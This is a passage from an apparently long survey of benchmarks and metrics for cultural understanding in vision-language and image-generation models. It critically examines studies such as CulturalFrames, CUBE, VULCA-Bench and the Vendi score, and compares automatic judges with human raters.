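With only three annotators, the filter also lets many contested norms through. Suppose 60% of people in a country would call a scene inappropriate and 40% would call it benign. Three annotators from that country would always reach a majority, so the image would pass the check. Its label would be "inappropriate" 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and "benign" the other 35%. Even if the country were evenly split between all three labels, three annotators would all disagree only 22% of the time. The benchmark leaves out some contested norms and records one side's view of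 other contested norms as correct.

An Iranian version would handle the guest standing on the cloth well. It would do worse with a man and a woman shaking hands when introduced, which some Iranians find ordinary and others improper. A visitor is more likely to need help with the handshake. A good answer is that it depends on the people and that a man should wait for the woman to offer her hand, but none of the three labels allows this. With perhaps 20 annotators per image, a team could keep such scenes and test whether models recognise the disagreement.

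### Applying what a model knows

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Its benchmark, CulturalToM-VQA, has 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 images of social scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and two annotators reviewed them after 40 hours of preparation on the cultures shown. One of the six tasks concerns violations of social norms. The question text gives the cultural expectation and the image shows the behaviour, so a model has to apply the norm but doesn't need to know it beforehand. NormViz requires a model to know the norm as well as apply it.

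The ten open models scored up to 93.88%, but their accuracy on questions about false beliefs ranged from 19% to 83%. According to the paper, high scores may partly reflect a preference for answers that describe people positively. Some questions may also not require the image. Two raters checked a sample of 533 questions and disagreed on almost a quarter of them about whether the image was needed.

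*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply what they know about food. Leading models scored 94% to 97% on standard four-option questions that match dishes with names, ingredients or cooking steps. When eight models had to choose which of four Chinese regional cuisines a pictured dish came from, the best scored only 56.1%. Accuracy averaged 78% for Sichuan food, with its bright red chilli oil, and 19%, below chance, for the plainer-looking food of Anhui.

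The models did better when given only the dish's name, with any mention of the region removed, than when given the image. GPT-5 scored 69.8% with the name alone, almost 12 points more than with the image. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models have the regional knowledge but cannot use it when the input is visual.

A simpler explanation for part of this gap is that a name usually identifies a dish, whereas a photograph of a brown stew could show several. People also found the regional task hard, and their majority vote was right only 69.0% of the time. The 13-point gap between the models and people is therefore a fairer measure of the models' weakness than the 40-point gap between the two kinds of question. The recipes come from a single Chinese website, so the result may not hold for other cuisines.

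### Five layers of meaning in art

VULCA-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, pairs artworks with expert critiques and asks models to write their own. Its five layers of understanding are based on the art historian Erwin Panofsky's distinction between describing, decoding and interpreting a picture. For a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms, the layers might be:

| Layer | What a critique would mention |
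|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | Plum blossoms on a branch |
| 2. Technical analysis | Ink wash |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Resilience in hardship |
| 4. Historical context | The artist's place in the "Four Gentlemen" tradition of plant painting |
| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | "Spirit resonance" (*qiyun shengdong*), an ideal of Chinese painting |

Each tradition has its own checklist of 25 to 30 points, so a critique of Indian art can refer to *rasa*, a theory of aesthetic emotion, instead of a European concept. But the eight "traditions" are an odd set, since one is murals and another is the collection of the Hermitage, a Russian museum. Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the pairs.

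In a pilot with 336 artworks, five models from 2024 and 2025 covered 78% to 89% of the points in the lower two layers but only 41% to 58% in the upper three. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that cultural interpretation is a different level of ability. But the experts' critiques also cover less of the upper layers, 70% to 89% compared with at least 93% for the lower two. The pilot also detected points by matching keywords, which works less well for abstract ideas that a writer can phrase in many ways. For both reasons, the models' real deficit is probably smaller than the raw gap of 31 to 40 percentage points.

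Keyword scoring can also reward empty phrases. Some models mentioned *qiyun shengdong* without saying where in the painting it appears. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, a companion study, therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare critiques by 15 models with expert ones and rate them from 1 to 5 on coverage, cultural alignment, depth, accuracy and writing quality. The keyword measure of coverage barely agreed with Claude's ratings (0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement).

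The models differed most in depth and least in writing quality. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest rating for depth (4.41) but only 3.33 for accuracy, while GPT-5 was the most accurate at 3.85. A museum visitor could easily mistake the more elaborate critique for the more reliable one.

Thirteen of the 15 models got higher ratings for critiques of Western art than of Chinese art. The gap remained when the team hid the culture label from a judge. Contrary to the paper's conclusion, this doesn't rule out bias in the judging, because a critique of a Chinese ink painting reveals its tradition without a label. AI judges also disagreed so strongly that the team relied on just one.

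### Fire festivals and wildfires

The same visible element can have very different meanings. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) used fire to test whether models can tell these meanings apart. They showed nine models 77 images of festivals and emergencies and asked them to name the "cultural event or tradition". The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model.

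| Event | Place or community | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 84% |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 64% |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 41% |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 31% |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 21% |
| Sadeh | Iran | 2% |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 2% |
| Huobajie | Yi people, China | 0% |

The paper attributes the pattern to a bias towards Western events. Samhuinn, a Scottish event, does not fit this explanation because models recognised it no more often than Sadeh. How well known each event is online may explain the results better. The samples are also small. The scores for Guy Fawkes Night are multiples of one third, so it apparently had only three images. One example in the paper shows GPT-4o recognising Huobajie, but the paper's results give the model 0% for that event.

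The models correctly identified 70% to 100% of the ten emergencies. Some errors were serious, such as mistaking a wildfire for Burning Man or Guy Fawkes Night. To stress-test the models, the team worded the question as if the image showed a cultural event, which made this mistake more likely. A neutral question such as "What is happening here?" would give a better estimate of how often models make the mistake in ordinary use.

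### Rebuilding an object from its description

*Polytropos* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model's description of a museum object preserves. Five VLMs described 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. An image generator then drew each object from the description alone, and GPT-4.1-mini named the culture in the drawing without seeing the description or the original photograph. Another model compared that answer with the museum's record.

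GPT-4.1-mini recognised the recorded culture in 54.55% to 59.09% of the drawings, compared with 52.14% of the original photographs. Jiang and colleagues argue that the descriptions replace a particular object with a typical example of its culture. Some cases support this. For example, one model described naturally patterned Chinese stone panels as ink paintings on stone and placed them in the tradition of scholar-painters.

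The overall figures are weaker evidence. The improvement over photographs was statistically clear for only two of the five describing models. The larger improvement was for GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the model that named the cultures. The describing models received catalogue information as well as images, and a description could name the culture, so a match doesn't show that a model interpreted the object correctly.

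GPT-4.1-mini reported recognising the specific object in only 2.67% of the photographs and 0.49% of the drawings. The test could therefore hardly have detected an accurate drawing, and the low rate for drawings is weak evidence that they lost detail. Descriptions by museum curators are a more useful comparison. For the 230 objects with such descriptions, drawings based on them matched the recorded culture 52.17% of the time, compared with 52.61% to 57.83% for drawings based on the models' descriptions.

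A higher score is therefore not necessarily better. If a model described a photograph of a plain dinner on a sofreh in Isfahan as "a traditional Persian feast", the generator might add a samovar and an ornate carpet. The generated image would be easier to recognise as Iranian but less like the dinner in the photograph.

### Whether experts speak for a culture

The art benchmarks use specialists' judgments as their standard. VULCA-Bench's annotators have specialised for at least ten years, most hold a doctorate, and a single person wrote the Korean critiques. Many Chinese viewers would probably connect plum blossoms with resilience, but far fewer could explain *qiyun shengdong*. Every reference critique must cover at least 70% of the checklist, which favours an academic way of discussing art. A model could score well by writing like an art historian while missing what a painting means to a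 family that hangs it for the new year.

The best argument for relying on experts is that they supply a standard others can check. A painting's date, maker and technique do not depend on popular opinion. Reviewers compared 100 samples from VULCA-Bench with museum catalogues and reference works and found that about 98% were factually accurate.

This reply works well for technique and history but less well for symbolism and aesthetics. In the companion study, experts who rated the same critiques agreed only weakly on alignment, depth and accuracy (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more strongly on coverage and writing quality (0.54). The study uses the expert critique as a point of reference, not as the only legitimate interpretation.

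The practical solution is to use different references for different layers. Experts can settle how and when an object was made. For symbolism, a team could also ask ordinary members of the culture what the object means to them and report how many give each answer. If most Chinese respondents mentioned resilience and almost none mentioned spirit resonance, a model that omitted resilience would fail many more of its users than one that omitted spirit resonance.

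## Geographic diversity and cultural faithfulness of generated images

A VLM interprets an existing picture, whereas a text-to-image model must fill in everything the prompt leaves open, from the type of stove to the view from the window. Researchers judge these details for geographic diversity, which is how much of a thing's real variety a set of images covers, and for cultural faithfulness, which can be judged from a single image.

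A model can do well on either diversity or faithfulness and badly on the other. A hundred faithful pictures of an Iranian dinner may all show the same carpet and the same grandmother. By contrast, in *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, and got varied pictures that did not look like pottery at all.

### Comparing generated images with photographs

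Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, measure diversity by comparing generated images of everyday objects with real photographs from the same region. They first compute an embedding of each image, so that similar images lie close together. Around each real photograph the researchers draw a sphere that reaches as far as one of its nearest neighbours among the other real photographs. They then calculate two scores:

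precision = generated images that fall inside at least one sphere / all generated images

coverage = spheres that contain at least one generated image / all spheres

Precision is a proxy for realism and coverage for variety. Suppose the real photographs from West Asia show four stoves: two similar gas cooktops, a portable burner and a freestanding oven. A model generates four images. Three resemble the cooktops and fall inside the spheres around both, while the fourth shows a basin of burning coal and falls inside none. Precision is 75% and coverage is 50%. If the model had drawn a fourth cooktop instead of the basin, precision would rise to 100% but coverage would still be 50%.

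Both scores depend on the photographs. Hall and colleagues used two collections, which differ in what they set out to show:

| | GeoDE | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers | Residents of each region | Professionals and volunteers, who sought out poor and remote places |
| Regions | Africa, the Americas, Europe, and East, Southeast and West Asia | Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe |
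| Size of the object | At least a quarter of the picture | No minimum |
| Photographs used | 27 objects, 180 photographs of each per region | 95 objects, with about 2,700 photographs from Europe and 9,000 from Asia |

A 2023 study tested five models with prompts such as "car", "car in Africa" and "car in" a particular country. When the prompt named only the object, scores were similar across regions. When it also named a region, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia were less realistic and less varied than those for Europe and the Americas, when compared with the real photographs in GeoDE. The "African" cars were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in those photographs. Naming a country instead of a region made the images more varied for most models and regions.

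Two newer versions of a latent diffusion model, both numbered 2.1, had lower precision and coverage than version 1.5. Hall and colleagues suggest that extra training on attractive pictures made the newer versions' images less like ordinary photographs.

The choice of comparison photographs can reverse a result. Adding a region to the prompt lowered the scores of four of the five models when measured against GeoDE, but improved the scores for Africa when measured against Dollar Street. Hall and colleagues attribute this to Dollar Street having more low-income settings and more visible backgrounds, which resemble the models' stereotyped images. A rusty car on a dirt road may therefore count as realistic against Dollar Street but not against GeoDE. Neither collection is a random sample of African cars, so neither can show how typical such a car is.

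Coverage also depends on how people take photographs. Generated images of dogs had lower coverage for West Asia than for other regions, apparently because GeoDE's West Asian photographs more often show dogs lying by grass and seen from above. Showing dogs from the side can therefore lower a model's coverage without misrepresenting the region.

### Objects and their backgrounds

A low score for "car in Africa" could be due to the car or to the road. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by using a segmentation model to outline the object, then comparing objects and backgrounds separately with those in GeoDE. It evaluates one early model, latent diffusion 1.5.

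Backgrounds were less realistic than objects and differed more between regions. Background coverage for Southeast Asia, the best region, was twice that for Africa, while object coverage for the best region was only 1.2 times that for the worst. The generated African backgrounds rarely included paved streets or plain grey buildings. None of the generated African cars was a red sedan, although GeoDE has photographs of them, and more than 90% of the cars were dirty and rusty. The generated images for Europe oddly showed cooking pots outdoors on stone or against brick walls.

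The researchers then changed the wording from "car in Africa" to "African car". The table gives averages over all regions, except in the last row.

| Score | "Car in Africa" | "African car" |
|---|---|---|
| Object precision | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Object coverage | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Background precision | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Background coverage | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Background coverage, worst region | 0.28 | 0.42 |

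This small change increased background coverage by 52% in the worst region. The prompt "car in Africa" can reasonably be read as a request to show Africa as well as a car, and an outdoor scene is the easiest way to do that. Part of the regional gap that Hall and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from their wording, and measuring how much would require a benchmark with more than one template.

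### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure of variety that needs no reference photographs. It starts with a table of similarities, K, in which 1 means that two images are the same and 0 that they have nothing in common. For n images, the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and they are more equal when the images differ more from one another.

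A model might generate three pictures of an Iranian dinner. A and B both show a family on a red carpet and have a similarity of 0.8. C shows students eating in a dormitory and has nothing in common with either.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and 1. Dividing by three gives 0.600, 0.067 and 0.333, so

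VS = exp(0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366) = exp(0.853) ≈ 2.35

The three pictures score about 2.35, which means they are as varied as about 2.35 completely different pictures. The score would be 1.89 if A and B were identical, 1 if all three were identical, and 3 if all three were completely different.

The score depends on which features the similarity function compares. For example, changing the carpet in an image increases the score if the function compares colours, but not if it compares only dishes. The score also doesn't measure whether the images match the prompt. Images of an Iranian dinner, a sushi bar and a blank wall could together score close to 3 for the prompt "Iranian dinner", which is why Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

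In *Beyond Aesthetics*, Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues evaluate both cultural faithfulness and diversity with CUBE, a benchmark that covers cuisine, landmarks and art in Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. They aim to measure the variety of cultural artefacts in a set of images, whereas earlier work measured visual variety. Ten images of the same stew from different angles would therefore count as low diversity for the prompt "Image of Nigerian dish".

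To list existing artefacts, the team collected about 300,000 from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. An algorithm started from general entries such as "dish", followed links to more specific ones, and kept those with a country attached. GPT-4 models then removed wrong entries and added popular ones that were missing. The collection makes it possible to measure variety on a large scale, but it omits, for example, a regional dish that neither Wikidata nor GPT-4 associates with Nigeria.

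CUBE measures diversity with a quality-weighted Vendi score. As Rege and colleagues describe it, this is the Vendi score multiplied by the images' average quality, using ratings from a model trained on human preferences. Very different sets of images can therefore get the same score. For example, three varied images with a Vendi score of 2.35 and an average quality of 0.5 would score about 1.17, and so would three similar images with a Vendi score of 1.3 and an average quality of 0.9. Someone choosing a model would need to see the Vendi score and the average quality separately.

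### Whether varied images are less representative

Rege and colleagues compared diversity scores with human judgements. Their dataset has 300 artefacts from 64 countries, in six areas such as food, fashion and celebrations. Three people from the relevant country rated each image from 1 to 5 on questions including how likely they were to find such an image in their country. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between three diversity scores and these ratings of representativeness.

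| Diversity score | Images it compares | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, a measure of visual difference | Several of one artefact, from the same prompt | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Vendi score | All artefacts in a category | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| CuRe's own score | One artefact, from shorter and longer prompts | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.07 |

Quality-weighting the Vendi score did not change its correlations. Rege and colleagues conclude that all the diversity scores correlate negatively with human judgement and that current models trade accuracy for diversity. The table only partly supports this. The Vendi score barely correlates with the ratings, and with 300 artefacts, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.11 in either direction. Only CuRe's own score has a clearly negative correlation, and only for the two newer models.

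That score also doesn't measure variety in the usual sense, because it mixes images from prompts that give only an artefact's name with images from prompts that add its category, its country or both. For banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, the name and country produced a man, and only the full description produced a dumpling. The images differ because the model hasn't learned what banku is, so Ghanaians can be expected to give them low ratings. The negative correlation is therefore good evidence that models draw artefacts they haven't learned inconsistently, but much weaker evidence that variety makes images less faithful.

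The raters also judged images one at a time. Someone who sees one picture of a Ghanaian meal can say whether it looks right, but can't tell whether the other 99 pictures in the set look the same. A study would have to show people whole sets of images to find out whether they value variety.

### Faithfulness of single artefacts

CUBE tests faithfulness, which Kannen and colleagues call cultural awareness, with 1,000 prompts that each name one artefact. They chose well-known ones, using the number of Google results for a user in the country as a guide to local popularity. Trained raters from each country then answered three questions about every image:

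1. Does the item belong to your country? (Yes, no or maybe)
2. If so, how well does it match the description? (1 to 5)
3. How realistic does the image look? (1 to 5)

An image's ratings for faithfulness and realism can differ a great deal. One picture of sushi scored 5 for faithfulness but 1 for realism, because the fish looked like glossy plastic. A picture for "lavallière", a French necktie, was realistic but showed something else.

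Both models tested, Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, scored lower for countries such as Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria than for richer ones, especially on faithfulness. The true gap may be larger. Faithfulness is rated only for images that first pass as coming from the right country, so an average may leave out the worst failures, such as a "Nigerian" dish that Nigerians wouldn't recognise as Nigerian. Famous artefacts are also the easiest to depict, because the web has the most pictures of them.

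CUBE tests images of a single object on a plain background, which are a small part of what people ask image models for. As *When Cultures Meet* (2025) points out, each image also represents only one culture, so CUBE couldn't test a picture of a wedding between a Nigerian and an Italian.

### CulturalFrames and unstated expectations

CulturalFrames, by Nayak and colleagues, tests whole scenes. It has 983 prompts about 10 countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. About a third of the prompts concern important dates, a quarter concern etiquette, and the rest are split fairly evenly among religion, family and greetings. Typical prompts are "Iranian family praying together at home" and "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple".

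Short prompts like these leave most of the scene unspecified. Given "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", a model could match the prompt's wording by drawing two beautifully dressed people facing each other. But without the sacred fire and the priest, which are implicit expectations, the image would not show a Hindu wedding as Hindus know it.

Safety filters blocked some prompts, so the four models produced 3,637 images instead of the intended 3,932. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly under rules against depicting children, while GPT-Image refused five. The comparison included only prompts that all four models had answered. This is fair to the models, but the scores don't show how often users would get no image. For example, a teacher in Isfahan who wants a picture of a family dinner may get nothing from Imagen 3.

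The images received 10,911 ratings in all. The average scores for fit to the prompt, out of 1, were:

| Model | Fit to prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 0.85 |
| Imagen 3 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.66 |
| Flux 1.0-dev | 0.63 |

GPT-Image had the best cultural fit in every country, but better fit did not mean fewer stereotypes. Raters flagged between 10% and 16% of each model's images as stereotypical, and Flux had the lowest rate despite ranking last for fit. In six of the ten countries, the two closed models (GPT-Image and Imagen 3) produced more stereotypical images than the other models.

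These rates probably miss some stereotyping. Each rater saw one image per model and prompt, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a stereotype is often visible only across many images. A picture of an elderly Iranian man praying in a mosque, for example, is unremarkable unless every picture of an Iranian man shows him praying, and only a test of diversity would detect that pattern.

### What the 44% figure means

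Nayak and colleagues' headline result is that models miss cultural expectations 44% of the time, and that among these failures 68% involve explicit expectations and 49% implicit ones. It is easy to misread this as saying that models ignore two-thirds of what a prompt says. The 44% is the share of ratings below a full score. The other two percentages are shares of that 44%, and they add up to more than 100% because some ratings mention both kinds of failure. Converted to shares of all ratings, the figures are:

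| Rating | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|
| Full alignment | 56% |
| Only explicit failures | 22% |
| Only implicit failures | 14% |
| Both | 8% |

Explicit failures therefore appear in about 30% of all ratings (0.44 × 0.68) and implicit ones in about 22% (0.44 × 0.49).

"Failure" also includes partial success, because a rating of 0.5 counts the same as a 0. The average across all ratings was about 0.73, so the 44% of ratings below 1 fell short by about 0.6 points on average. This suggests that in roughly three-quarters of the "failures" the rater gave 0.5, judging that the picture partly fit, and in the rest gave 0.

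The division between explicit and implicit is less clear than the percentages suggest. Raters highlighted the prompt words that the image depicted badly, and these prominently included words such as "Iranian", "Brazilian" and "Japanese". Their comments show that they often chose these words because something typical of the country was missing. If "an Iranian family eating dinner" is shown without a sofreh, one rater may call this an unstated expectation and another may highlight "Iranian". Some of the surprisingly many explicit failures are probably cases like this, which would make unstated cultural knowledge a bigger problem than the 49% suggests.

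### Differences between countries

The kind of complaint varied by country. About two-thirds of the comments in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned something the prompt had stated, compared with about half in India, China and South Africa and about a third in Japan and Iran. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly mentioned things the prompt had left out, such as missing rituals, clothing or local settings.

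Nayak and colleagues read this as a sign that models fail on implicit expectations more often for countries in Asia and the Middle East. Raters in different countries may also notice different things, and these comments aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Stereotype flags fit the first explanation, since all four models received them most often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran.

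Raters also reported different kinds of error for different regions. Images of Asian countries often misrepresented traditions and religious practices or relied on stereotypes. African scenes tended to look generic or Westernised, and Canadian ones lacked Indigenous people and the country's ethnic variety. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their country in the images. The team found the same pattern when they compared Imagen 3's images automatically. Images of Asian countries formed distinct groups, while those of other regions were mixed together.

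A model can fail by exaggerating a culture or by leaving it out, and the two faults need opposite corrections. Asking for more local detail would improve a picture of a Polish family that could be from anywhere, but it could worsen a picture of a Japanese family that already exaggerates the culture.

### Prompts in other languages

Most of these tests use English prompts. Someone who types "a traditional building" in Turkish may expect a Turkish building without having to say so. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CultureBench, a set of 7,932 images and captions from 15 language or region groups. Each image has two captions translated into the local language, one that names only the object and one that adds a cultural description.

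Two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each generated image as one of the 15 groups or "unrecognisable". When the prompt named only the object, they identified the intended group in 9% of images from Stable Diffusion XL and 25% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best existing model. Choosing at random among the 15 groups would give about 7%. Adding a cultural description to the prompt raised the figure for two multilingual models, from 23% to 44% for AltDiffusion and from 22% to 36% for PEA-Diffusion.

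Shi and colleagues conclude that the models contain cultural knowledge but don't use it unless prompted to. As evidence, they switched off the internal units in PEA-Diffusion that responded most to cultural words, which reduced recognition from 36% to 8%. Switching off the same number of random units reduced it only to 33%. Amplifying the cultural units raised recognition for object-only prompts from 22% to 34% without retraining.

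This is fairly strong evidence that the models can produce recognisable local details. It doesn't show that the details are faithful, because the VLMs only had to guess the culture, and a caricature is easy to recognise. However, the researchers tried to exclude stereotypes from their reference images, and 50 experts in cultural studies also preferred the adjusted model's pictures, so caricature is less likely to explain the whole gain. The VLMs' accuracy on the real photographs would be a better target than 100%, because some of the objects are things like "silver milk jug", and many real milk jugs give no clue to where they come from.

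Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, study the opposite problem, in which the language of the prompt overrides its meaning. SoS stands for "surface over semantics", where the surface is the language and the semantics is what the prompt asks for. The team combined 171 cultural identities with phrases such as "a photo of a German person", had native speakers translate the prompts from English into 13 other languages, and gave them to seven models. The score for an image is

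SoS = similarity to the average image of the named culture − similarity to the average image for the prompt's language

If a Finnish prompt asks for a German person, and the resulting picture has a similarity of 0.60 to the average "German" picture and 0.68 to the average picture from Finnish prompts, its score is the difference, −0.08. A negative score means that the prompt's language influenced the picture more than the prompt's meaning did. On 450 images, the score agreed with the majority of three human annotators 74% of the time.

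Six of the seven models had a negative average, down to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion averaged 0.05, but even its images followed the language more than the meaning in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training had not explicitly included. Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. They define "strong" as the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter would count as strong however small the effect was. The result therefore shows that the problem extends beyond one or two models, but not how serious it is.

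More than two-thirds of one Stable Diffusion model's images for prompts in Finnish contained trees, often in snowy forests, whatever nationality the prompt named. For prompts in Amharic, descriptions of more than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's images included words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". Almost a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's images for prompts in Chinese were described with the word "blood".

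In a comparison of such words with an existing list of stereotypes, FLUX's images for Chinese prompts matched 62% of the Chinese entries, while its images for Finnish prompts matched none. The Finnish list has only one entry, "sauna", so the snowy forests in the Finnish images didn't count as a match.

The language of a prompt can change an image without making it more local, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, although Shi and colleagues find that language has too little influence and Holtermann and colleagues find that it has too much. A Hindi prompt, for example, may produce an image that differs from the English one but is no more Indian. Kandinsky 3's images for prompts in Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and several other languages often looked dreamlike or contained butterflies, probably more because the model handles these languages poorly than because it associates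 such images with the people who speak them.

How much the prompt's language should influence the image also depends on the request. Someone who asks in Persian for "a family dinner" may well want a sofreh, but presumably not if they ask for a German family dinner. Holtermann and colleagues similarly distinguish "house of the president", where the language is a useful clue, from "a medieval knight", where it should make no difference. A test that covers only one kind of request would reward a model for always following the language or for always ignoring it.

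### Image models of 2026

All the results so far come from models released by 2025, and image models have improved greatly since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10 out of 10 for general quality and 8.96 for following the prompt. GPT Image 1, which is probably the model that led Nayak and colleagues' test, scored 5.25 and 5.48. Explicit failures, the most common kind in CulturalFrames, have therefore probably become rarer.

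It is less clear how much the newer models have improved on unstated expectations, because general image quality is a poor guide to cultural faithfulness. Rege and colleagues compared their ratings with a public "arena" where people vote for the better of two images. Based on the arena's scores, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 in about 93% of votes. But people from the countries concerned rated the newer model's images only slightly more representative, at 2.99 out of 5 compared with 2.72.

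Cultural tests have also expanded in 2026. *CultureScore* (2026) evaluates generated video and uses 45 raters, five from each of nine countries (the CulturalFrames countries except Iran). *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic AI models, describes a benchmark of 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Islamic and Arab life, with Gemini as the judge. One of its prompts, "An Arab man praying in the desert at sunset", is itself a cliché, so a model can follow it perfectly and still produce a clichéd image.

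Rewriting prompts before the image model receives them may be an easy way to fix some of the remaining failures. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add objects, people and settings that the originals left out. An AI judge's average rating of Flux's images rose from 7.3 to 8.4, but no people rated the new images. Part of the gain may also be luck, since a second attempt at the worst cases will often turn out better anyway.

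*GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests difficult prompts but does not focus on culture, suggests that the choice of rewriter matters. Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while a smaller model built for prompt rewriting brought almost no improvement. For cultural prompts, a rewriter also needs cultural knowledge to add details such as the sacred fire at the wedding.

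Rewriting prompts can also reduce diversity. If the rewriter adds a sofreh to every Iranian dinner, more images will look right to Iranian raters, but none will show the families who eat at a table. Teams that use a rewriter should therefore generate many images from each prompt and check how much they vary, as well as whether each one looks right.

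## Automatic scores as substitutes for human cultural judgement

Checking how much a model's images vary means looking at many of them, and human raters are slow and expensive. Many teams therefore use automatic scores to estimate human judgements. The AI judge in *Fanar 2.0*, for example, rates each image from 0 to 100 on twelve criteria, including whether its clothing and Islamic context are correct. Such a score is only useful if it matches the judgements of people whose culture the image shows.

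### How the scores work

CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between an image's CLIP embedding, u, and its prompt's, v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) for the image and (4, 3) for the prompt, the similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. This single score covers the whole image, so a missing sofreh may barely change it.

HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward learn from people's choices between images. HPSv2, for instance, is a version of CLIP with further training on such choices. Training of this kind usually assumes that the gap between two images' scores, r, determines how likely people are to prefer one of them:

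P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People would choose an image with a score of 1.2 over one with a score of 0.5 about 67% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The scores depend on who made the choices, and people who compare two pictures side by side often pick the better-looking one.

TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions. For "an Iranian family eating dinner on the floor at home", the questions might be whether there is a family, whether they are eating, whether they are on the floor and whether they are indoors. A VLM answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones, so three out of four gives 0.75. None of the questions would concern the cloth, because the prompt doesn't mention it. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the picture shows what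 the prompt describes, and the score is the probability a VLM gives to the answer "yes".

VIEScore and UnifiedReward come closest to imitating a human rater. VIEScore prompts a model such as GPT-4o for a rating and a written reason. UnifiedReward is a much smaller VLM trained on human ratings and preferences. Either could detect the missing cloth if the underlying model has learned that Iranians would expect it.

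### Agreement with the CulturalFrames raters

Nayak and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare metrics from all four families with their raters' scores. For fit to the prompt, UnifiedReward reached 0.31 and VIEScore 0.30, while the raters correlated with one another at 0.38. The other metrics did clearly worse. For the overall score, VIEScore reached 0.31 and UnifiedReward 0.28, compared with 0.42 among the raters.

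Agreement on image quality was even weaker. UnifiedReward reached 0.17 and VIEScore was slightly higher, but DeQA, a model built specifically to assess image quality, was close to zero.

Training on human ratings seems to help even when the ratings are unrelated to culture. Without this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model UnifiedReward is built on, reached only 0.17 for fit to the prompt.

VIEScore's written reasons matched the raters' complaints poorly. Nayak and colleagues had four language models grade how well the reasons covered the faults in images where at least two raters had reported one. The average grade was 2.19 out of 5. People reviewed 100 of the grades and found them consistent. A team that used these reasons to decide what to fix would therefore often fix the wrong thing.

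Giving GPT-4o the human raters' guidelines raised the grade to 2.37 and the correlation for fit to the prompt from 0.30 to 0.32, so better instructions evidently solve only a small part of the problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and newer models may give better ratings and reasons.

### The human ceiling

UnifiedReward's scores have a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings. People agree only weakly with one another on the same task: the correlation between human raters, often called the human ceiling, is 0.38. UnifiedReward reaches 82% of that ceiling, so by this standard it is nearly as good as a person.

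The name is misleading, however, because a metric can exceed this "ceiling". Suppose each rating combines a judgement that all raters share with some personal variation. When two raters are compared, both add personal variation, whereas a perfect metric would add none. If two raters correlate at 0.38, a metric that captured the shared judgement exactly would correlate with one rater at √0.38 ≈ 0.62. Averaging three raters removes some of their personal variation, so the same metric would correlate with the average at

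√(3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38)) ≈ 0.80

| Standard of comparison | Correlation | 0.31 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.38 | 82% |
| A perfect metric with one rater | 0.62 | 50% |
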